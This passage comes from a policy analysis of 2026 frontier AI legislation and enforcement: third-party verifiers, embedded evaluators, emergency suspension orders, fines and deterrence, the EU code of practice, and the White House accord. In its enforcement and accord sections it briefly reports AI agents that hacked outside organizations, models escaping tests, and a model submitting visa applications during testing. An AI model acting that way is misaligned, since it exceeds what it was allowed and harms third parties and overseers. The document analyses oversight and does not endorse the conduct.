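| 1 July | The developer sends the Under Secretary that opinion and the key findings, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

The developer must respond to the recommendations, but this part of the bill does not directly require it to follow them. The developer could reply that it intends to do nothing, receive an unfavourable opinion and publish a summary of both on time. The Under Secretary's regulations must specify when corrective action is compulsory, so the developer's duty to act depends largely on how they are written. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce,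 who may suspend the model.

If new evidence leads an IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This power could serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat if the Under Secretary chose some reports at random and had a different IVO check them. The bill does not require this, and using the power only after an accident would remove most of its deterrent effect.

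### When a verifier misses a danger

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO misled the government about its plan, departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO has verified fails to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer didn't make.

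This gives an IVO a reason to put bad news in writing. If it suspects that a developer's monitoring is too weak and keeps quiet to please the client, it could lose its whole business when the monitoring fails. The rule also encourages overwarning, because an IVO could protect itself by listing 200 possible weaknesses in every report, which would make it harder for officials to find the three that matter. Ranking the weaknesses by severity, with a deadline for the worst, would make such a list less useful as a defence.

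The threat is weak if officials wait for a disaster. Suppose a lenient IVO approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is:

> 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The IVO would probably keep its licence and its clients throughout. The bill does not require officials to wait until someone is hurt to find safeguards inadequate, but somebody has to check the safeguards first. If there were only two IVOs, officials might also tolerate poor work from one, because revoking its licence would leave its clients with a single possible assessor. The bill would at least make such a shortage visible by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

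A small research group could not pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, so without protection from liability it might refuse to audit or fill its reports with disclaimers. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct.

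Such broad immunity gives an IVO less reason to be careful. It also covers only claims arising from a catastrophe. It would therefore protect an IVO that wrongly called a model safe, but if an IVO wrongly called a model dangerous and the developer lost $500 million in sales, the developer could still try to sue. An IVO worried about lawsuits would thus have a reason to be lenient. Congress could correct this by protecting any finding that an IVO made in good faith and with reasonable care, whether favourable or not. The annual compliance auditors get no immunity under this clause, although they too may have to report findings their clients dislike.

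The immunity and the licensing rules both encourage assessors to follow an approved procedure closely, which can turn an assessment into a checklist. If an IVO's plan names 15 network attacks for testing a model, the IVO's safest course is to run only those 15, even if an engineer mentions a worrying new behaviour in an interview. The requirement to keep methods current helps, but it works slowly. An agency could require assessors to reserve part of each assessment, perhaps a fifth of the time, for problems outside the plan.

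### Government, assigned and embedded evaluators

Other proposals change who employs the assessor or where the assessor works. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and so can watch the company make a decision, whereas an auditor who arrives twice a year relies on what the company wrote down. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

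| Model | Who can dismiss the evaluator | Who sees the findings | Who acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer, by hiring another IVO; the government can also revoke the licence | The government and the developer; the public sees a redacted copy | The developer must reply; the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | The government, as employer | The government | The Secretary of Commerce may stop a model |
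| METR at Anthropic (voluntary) | Anthropic, by ending METR's access | Anthropic, and the public when METR publishes a review | Anthropic, if it chooses to |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, unless an agency assigns the evaluator | The public, through a published review | An agency may seek fines or a block |

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, ahead of the December draft, and one of them, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). A developer cannot choose a lenient civil servant or threaten to take its business elsewhere, but it can complain to the evaluator's superiors, and an administration that wants a model released can move the evaluator to other work. Fixed terms for evaluators and a duty to publish the main findings would make such pressure harder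 to apply.

The arrangement between Anthropic and METR gives outsiders deep access without an act of Congress. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and can end the arrangement, and no law obliges the company to act on what METR finds. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reports, which shows that a company-chosen evaluator can be independent in practice. That independence depends on METR's willingness to risk its access and on Anthropic's tolerance of criticism, and another evaluator or company might behave differently.

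Anthropic's framework would make evaluators less dependent on the developer. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators by published criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and could face a waiting period before taking a job with a developer. They would have to keep confidential information secret but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the developer treated them during the review.

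The bill that Anthropic circulated in October left more to the developer's choice. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. That duty helps in the worst cases, but it does little to reduce the pressure to soften a finding that falls just short of "imminent". Hashim judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

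California's December bill, AB 1, would put embedded evaluation into law, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). Mowshowitz describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and notes that it is co-sponsored by the California Department of Justice, which co-sponsors only a handful of bills a year.

A statutory duty would stop a developer from ending outside evaluation when it became inconvenient, but it would not be enough if the developer could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. AB 1 has a section on the logistics of embedded evaluators, and its rules on removing them will matter as much as the requirement to have them. The evaluator's findings should also go directly to the state, where the attorney general already enforces SB 53 and could compare them with what the company has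 published.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can come to see its problems as its managers do. They eat lunch with the engineers, rely on them for explanations and may hope to work with them later. Bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment in Gujarat shows that better incentives can still change what auditors report, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

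An agency could move individual evaluators to another developer every 18 months or so, with an overlap so that newcomers could learn from those leaving. Because there are so few experts, it might instead have to keep them in place and send a second team once a year to repeat part of their work. The second team would know the company less well but would be more likely to question explanations that the resident evaluators had come to accept.

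A developer still needs a way to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets or ignores security rules. The law could let the developer ask the agency for a removal, with evidence, and require the agency to decide within ten days. The evaluator would keep working in the meantime unless the agency found an immediate security risk, and the developer would have no say in choosing a replacement.

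## Powers, penalties and the capacity to enforce

A developer that has locked out an evaluator may also ignore an agency's order to restore access, so the agency needs stronger powers as well. Regulators usually begin with a mild step, such as demanding information or ordering a correction. If that fails, they can turn to fines, injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), suspensions and recalls.

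In the EU, the European Commission can take most of these steps itself, and courts review its decisions afterwards. Under American frontier AI laws, an attorney general usually has to persuade a judge first. An agency is faster and can hire people who understand the technology, but its officials act as both accuser and judge. The timings in the table are rough.

| Step | Agency acting alone | Court acting at an official's request | Appeal and protection against abuse |
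|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Days or weeks; no proof of a breach | Weeks or months if the company resists; the demand must be lawful and relevant | The Commission must give its legal basis and purpose; an American company can ask a judge to narrow the demand |
| Correction order | Weeks or months; for systemic risk, an EU evaluation must first raise "serious and substantiated concern" | Months or years; the official must show that a breach is more likely than not | EU courts can annul the order later; an American judge hears the company first |
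| Fine | Months or years; the Commission must find intent or negligence | Often years; breach more likely than not | The EU's top court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine; an American company can appeal |
| Injunction | An EU interim measure can do the same job within days, if there is enough initial evidence of a breach | Days or weeks for a temporary injunction; the official usually has to show a strong case and irreparable harm | EU courts can suspend the measure; an American judge can narrow or lift the injunction |
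| Suspension | At once under the FRONTIER Act, on a preliminary determination of imminent danger | Days or weeks; same showing as for an injunction | The bill postpones most court review for up to 45 days; with an injunction, a judge is involved from the start |
| Recall | Weeks or months; the Commission must consider it "necessary and appropriate" | Usually after a trial, unless the danger is urgent | Either decision can go to a higher court, but customers may have left by then |

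### How the EU can escalate

*Article 91* lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over documents, and each request must warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can then test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the weights, the source code and all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests.

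The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" corrections and recalls, which it can enforce with fines. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for the harsher measures of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. EU courts would probably still apply the principle of proportionality, which rules out a recall if a milder step would work.

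A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies settle cases in the same way. Settling saves years of litigation, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would commit the developer to as little in a settlement as it does in a safety framework.

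California has far fewer options. The penalty section of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, provides only for a fine. The attorney general might get an injunction under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices generally, but he would have to convince a judge that it applies. The fine also applies only to "large" developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it hides one.

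### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The strongest American proposal for a suspension power is in the FRONTIER Act. The July House text, which Representative Trahan has since revised, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit the restriction to certain users or uses, or lift it once the developer had installed a particular safeguard.

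Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary holds the hearing, or has an officer hold it, and decides the application |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 9 July | A final order issued on 10 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

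The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both if the danger is too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the evidence and prove it is adequate. A developer that violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The main advantage is speed, since officials could act within hours if a model were helping someone release a pathogen. The protections are weaker. No court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the final order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a test that gives officials considerable deference. The Secretary must tell Congress about every order within three days but is required to publish only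 final ones, so the public might not learn of a 45-day suspension until it was over.

The definition does little to restrain the Secretary either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, "present" requires only that the chance exist now, which may be true of every very capable model. The drafters should require evidence that the harm itself could occur within weeks.

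### Why a recall cannot reach published weights

An open-weight model is harder to recall than a car. A car maker knows roughly who owns each car, and the owner benefits from the repair. The developer of an open-weight model often does not know who has the weights, the weights work without any connection to the developer, and a user who wants the model for a crime has a reason to keep it.

Even if 99% of 100,000 downloaders deleted their copies, 1,000 copies would remain, and each holder could make more in minutes.

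An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover fine-tuned versions of a suspended model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind an unrelated person who had downloaded the weights before the order. American courts may also be unable to reach someone who runs the model in another country.

A recall can still slow the spread. The developer could remove the file from its website, and cloud companies and model-sharing sites could stop hosting it. That would stop casual users more than determined ones.

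### The maximum fines

The largest fines are in Europe, where the European Commission's *Article 101* sets them as a share of the developer's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March amendments cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
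|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The attorney general seeks the fine |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, disclosure and audit duties | $1 million per violation per day | A court, if a federal or participating state attorney general sues |
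| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | A federal court in Washington |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies more on closing companies and imprisoning people.

The FRONTIER Act counts penalties by the day, so it would allow a fine of $100 million if a developer withheld a required report for 100 days. SB 53 does not specify whether each day is a new violation, so the developer would argue that it owed at most $1 million.

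The federal bill also lets state attorneys general enforce it, which helps if federal officials are reluctant. But if the federal attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case has to stop. It can restart only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits, so a federal official could probably use a lenient settlement to end a strong state case.

### When a fine deters

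A company that thinks only about money will obey the law if the expected fine is larger than what it gains by breaking it:

> fine > gain ÷ chance of being caught

If a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and launching early, and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter it.

American fines are far below that. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and 3% of it would be about $2 billion.

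The European maximum fine may be less sufficient than it looks, because it depends on revenue in the preceding financial year. Fortune put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at $1.4 billion. If the company had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed 3% of $5.6 billion, or $168 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain it deters at a 10% chance of being caught |
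|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | $10 million |
| EU, based on $5.6 billion in revenue | $168 million | $16.8 million |
| EU, based on $68 billion in revenue | About $2 billion | About $204 million |

The EU's formula is therefore weakest against the companies that are growing fastest. Legislators could correct this by using turnover from the most recent four quarters. Actual fines may also be well below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the code of practice.

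Raising the chance of being caught is often better than raising the fine. If that chance were 50%, the fine for the developer in the example would need to be only $100 million. Audits, complete logs and protected whistleblowers all raise that chance, and they also reveal the danger. A very large fine, by contrast, gives a company a strong reason to hide its mistakes.

Lower fines for self-reported breaches can reduce a developer's incentive to hide them. If a developer faces a $500 million fine and a 10% chance of being caught, hiding a breach costs it $50 million on average. It has a financial reason to come forward only if the fine for a self-reported breach is below $50 million. SB 53 bases the fine on the severity of the violation but does not guarantee a discount for self-reporting.

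Executives also care about their reputations and may want to avoid causing a disaster, so some will obey a law even if its fines are too small. The size of the fines matters most for a company that is falling behind its rivals and expects them to cheat.

### Staff and technical access

The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers over frontier models but a small staff to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. If a thorough evaluation took six people, the unit could run six at once, leaving nobody to read safety reports. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

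According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The Commission can also appoint outside evaluators, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an evaluator but cannot choose one.

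American authorities have less access to models, whatever their staffing.

| Authority | Access to models and records |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, employee-level access, weights and source code |
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Tests models that developers submit voluntarily |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk; SB 53 gives it no right to test a model |
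| California attorney general | Can seek evidence through an investigation or lawsuit |

New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department has broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that have strong legal teams, but it still needs staff who can interpret model evaluations.

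California's emergency office has a background in fires and earthquakes, but SB 27 would have it review limits on research computing every quarter. The reviews would require engineers who could earn far more at the companies they checked.

Fees could pay for such people. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers enough to maintain its register of developers, but not to review incidents, supervise auditors or prepare emergency orders. SB 53 charges developers nothing. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the $100 million would pay for 200 specialists at $500,000 each, including their equipment and overheads. The fee would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. A legislature should set it by formula, so that developers cannot bargain it down when they are unhappy with the agency.

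### The enforcement record so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about systemic risk.

The Commission became more forceful after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations.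 It was still uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. By late November the Commission had announced no fine or recall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

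Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission says it will try informal talks with developers before resorting to formal powers. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, but fined none of them in the first year. In January 2026 it used the same law to open an investigation of X over sexualized images made with its AI tool Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

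California chose to enforce SB 53 through the courts. The law has applied since January 2026, and the attorney general sued over OpenAI's testing in November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. A judge could order much more than the Commission has yet attempted, but litigation may take years, and the models involved will be obsolete long before it ends. The New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record because their duties have not yet taken effect.

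### The supply-chain dispute

The federal government has used much stronger powers against a frontier developer, under laws that Congress did not write for AI safety. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

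Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

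The government is right that an army cannot depend on software that a supplier might change or withdraw during a war, but it could have bought from another company or written continued access into the contract. The majority's reasoning also conflicts with safety policy, because a developer that can influence its model can also correct it or shut it down.

A suspension power would give officials even more leverage. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $8.3 billion in 45 days, so a provisional order suspending all its models for that long could cost it four times the $2 billion European fine. An official who wanted a company to drop its limits on military use might only need to threaten such an order.

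The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent officials from bypassing its safeguards by making emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would probably not have helped Anthropic, since the Pentagon gave a different reason. An administration could likewise avoid the bill's hearings and time limits by calling its concern a supply-chain or export problem.

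Congress could close part of this gap by forbidding agencies to restrict a developer because of its public statements or its refusal to sell for a particular use. It could also require the Secretary to explain why similar models from other companies did not need the same restriction, and let a court review a provisional order after 14 days. The Secretary could still stop a dangerous model within hours.

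## Choosing who writes the rules and how they change

Legislators have to decide how much detail to write into a statute and who should supply the rest. Congress can set a 14-day limit on emergency orders and leave it in place for decades because the limit doesn't depend on technology, but detailed rules for how developers guard model weights would become outdated as attackers find new methods.

### Precise rules and broad standards

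A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a precise rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a broad standard. A driver knows in advance what the speed limit requires, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to enforce it. The standard adapts to fog and empty roads, but the driver and the officer may disagree about what speed is reasonable until a court decides.

Writing a precise rule is worth the effort when thousands of people have to follow it. Frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so a supervisor could instead discuss a broad standard with each of them, as bank supervisors do. But someone needs the authority to explain the standard before anything goes wrong.

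Illinois's SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write audit standards, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. The law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few accepted standards. Bullock adds that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

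The table shows how a duty to secure model weights might read, depending on who supplies the detail. The wordings are hypothetical.

| Who supplies the detail | Wording | How it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | "A developer shall encrypt stored weights and let nobody copy them without two employees' approval." | A new vote | Attackers can adapt faster than legislators |
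| Agency, under a statute requiring "adequate security" | "A developer shall have outside testers attack its defences every six months and shall repair serious flaws within 30 days." | A new regulation, after public comment | Takes months and needs expert staff |
| Expert code | "Signatories will protect weights against organized criminals and dishonest employees, using the listed measures or others that work as well." | The drafters revise the code | Companies can refuse to sign |
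| Company | "A developer shall publish a plan for securing weights and follow it." | The company edits its plan | The plan can be weak |

Suppose attackers learn to read weights from a chip's memory while a model is running. A developer that ignored the danger would still comply with the legislature's rule, which covers only storage and copying. The agency's testers would probably find the flaw at their next visit. Signatories of the code would have to respond because they promised a result, but the company with its own plan might have promised nothing relevant.

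SB 53 takes the company approach. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is even less specific about weights. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the duty in full: "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights".

A sensible law would name the attackers that a developer must be able to resist, let the agency choose the tests, and let the company choose its tools. The choice of tests would then matter most. The blueprint would have CAISI, the federal testing body, develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if industry writes the benchmarks it is based on. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have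 outsiders validate them.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models broad duties to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS explains that legislators left the details to a code of practice because generative AI was so new. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and officials took part.

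Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the group on transparency and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. CSIS thinks this overlap of people explains more of the resemblance between European and American rules than any export of EU law does.

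The Act allows a developer to evaluate its own model, but the code's drafters went further and asked signatories to use independent evaluators. Industry objected that this exceeded the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Bengio's side had the better argument on safety, but the companies' complaint about process was reasonable because the drafters were unelected.

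If a developer signs the code, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code, though its duties under the Act stay the same. The Commission has warned that developers that do not sign may receive more requests for information. Following the code is not a complete defence, because only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The code serves as a stopgap until one exists. If a code proves inadequate, the Commission can write common rules itself, which gives companies a reason to help make the code work.

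By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is not backed by any statute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure managers fix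 the problems.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the voluntary American accord. Meta had refused to sign the EU code. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU code but not the accord.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The dates below come from Stan. The word "aim" in the last row is the White House's, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

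| Commitment | Deadline | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | How much authority the team has |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Which auditor to hire and when the audit ends |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether the meeting takes place on time |

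The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions open.

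The accord's main advantage is speed, since the companies agreed to board oversight and outside audits while Congress was deadlocked. Its text says it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". A legislator could turn the table above into a bill by filling in the last column and adding a penalty.

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, may influence what comes next. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump put the director of national intelligence and the Federal Trade Commission chairman in charge on 4 October. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force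 then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, and end in mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

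The FTC's involvement suggests one way to enforce the accord. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a signatory advertised an outside audit that never took place, the FTC might have a case. Its case would be much weaker if the audit took place but examined very little, because the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must see.

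### Writing rules while the models change

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, had a public model of the same class by June, and released new versions in November. At that pace, a regulator that spent 18 months writing a rule would see about five releases before the rule took effect.

The FRONTIER Act's 180 days for rules on verifiers' independence and the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait for most of its measures could both prove too short. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but Khan notes that by June 2026 a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

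American agencies are slow partly because they must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because it proposes "adaptive" institutions without mentioning this process. Open consultation makes it harder for one company to shape a rule privately, and a predictable procedure lets companies plan. Before they consider skipping consultation, legislators should therefore look for ways to protect the public during the delay.

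A statute could impose interim duties that apply until the agency's own rule replaces them. For example, it could require developers to encrypt stored weights, log every access and report any theft within 72 hours, starting on the day the statute takes effect. If the agency missed its deadline, these duties would continue, so a company could not escape regulation by dragging out the consultation. Interim duties have to be simple, because nobody will have had time to work out exceptions, and they suit security and reporting better than the evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

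A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, would have ended its transparency and audit duties after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date makes it easier for sceptics to accept a law based on uncertain science and forces Congress to look at the evidence again.

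A three-year sunset can leave little time to evaluate a law if verification starts late. Suppose Congress passed such a law on 1 March 2027 with a sunset on 1 March 2030, and verifiers could not begin until 1 January 2029, which is possible under the FRONTIER Act's licensing timetable. The public would get 14 months of verification, or about two six-monthly reports, before Congress had to judge whether the law worked. Starting the three years at the first assessment would give Congress much better evidence.

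Sunsets also help companies that would rather have no law, since Congress can end the duties by doing nothing. A scheduled review avoids this because the duties stay in force while officials reconsider them. But officials can review a rule and leave it alone, so a statute could require them either to propose a change or to explain in public why none is needed. It could also require an extra review after any serious incident. A review every five years would be of little use in this field. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations that a House AI task force had published less than two years earlier.

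### Duties that depend on other duties

Some duties cannot work on the day they take effect, however well legislators write them. Khan argues that the most important duties in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods and institutions that do not exist yet, which makes the blueprint a sequence, though it looks like a list of obligations.

| Duty in the blueprint | What has to exist first | How ready it is |
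|---|---|---|
| Publish safety frameworks and model reports | An agreed format | Nearly ready, since companies and existing laws provide templates |
| Protect whistleblowers | A definition of the "severe risk" they may report | Legal models exist, but the definition is missing |
| Report critical safety incidents | A clear trigger, deadline and recipient | Could take years if officials cannot agree on the trigger |
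| Evaluate models for loss of control and self-improvement | Accepted ways to measure both | Not ready |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Qualified auditors and common standards | Not ready |
| Keep unevaluated models off government systems | A recognized evaluation that any developer can obtain | Depends on the evaluation methods |

The blueprint accounts for part of the problem by proposing to build up CAISI's staff and funding before making evaluations mandatory, and to add new responsibilities gradually. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Khan expects experts' salaries and secure computing facilities to be tighter constraints than computing power for tests.

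Khan points out that with about five frontier developers to assess, government evaluators might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of certified auditors. The SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to check, as with cloud services that want federal contracts. The number of AI assessments could also grow quickly if each new version and internal use required one, so Khan considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable.

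Khan's most serious warning is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress could cancel the state laws in one sentence, but their federal replacement might take years to build. If Congress cancelled them before the replacement was ready, developers could spend those years under weaker rules than they face now. Congress could copy SB 53's disclosure duties immediately, but methods for measuring loss of control still have to be invented.

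### One national rule or a federal floor

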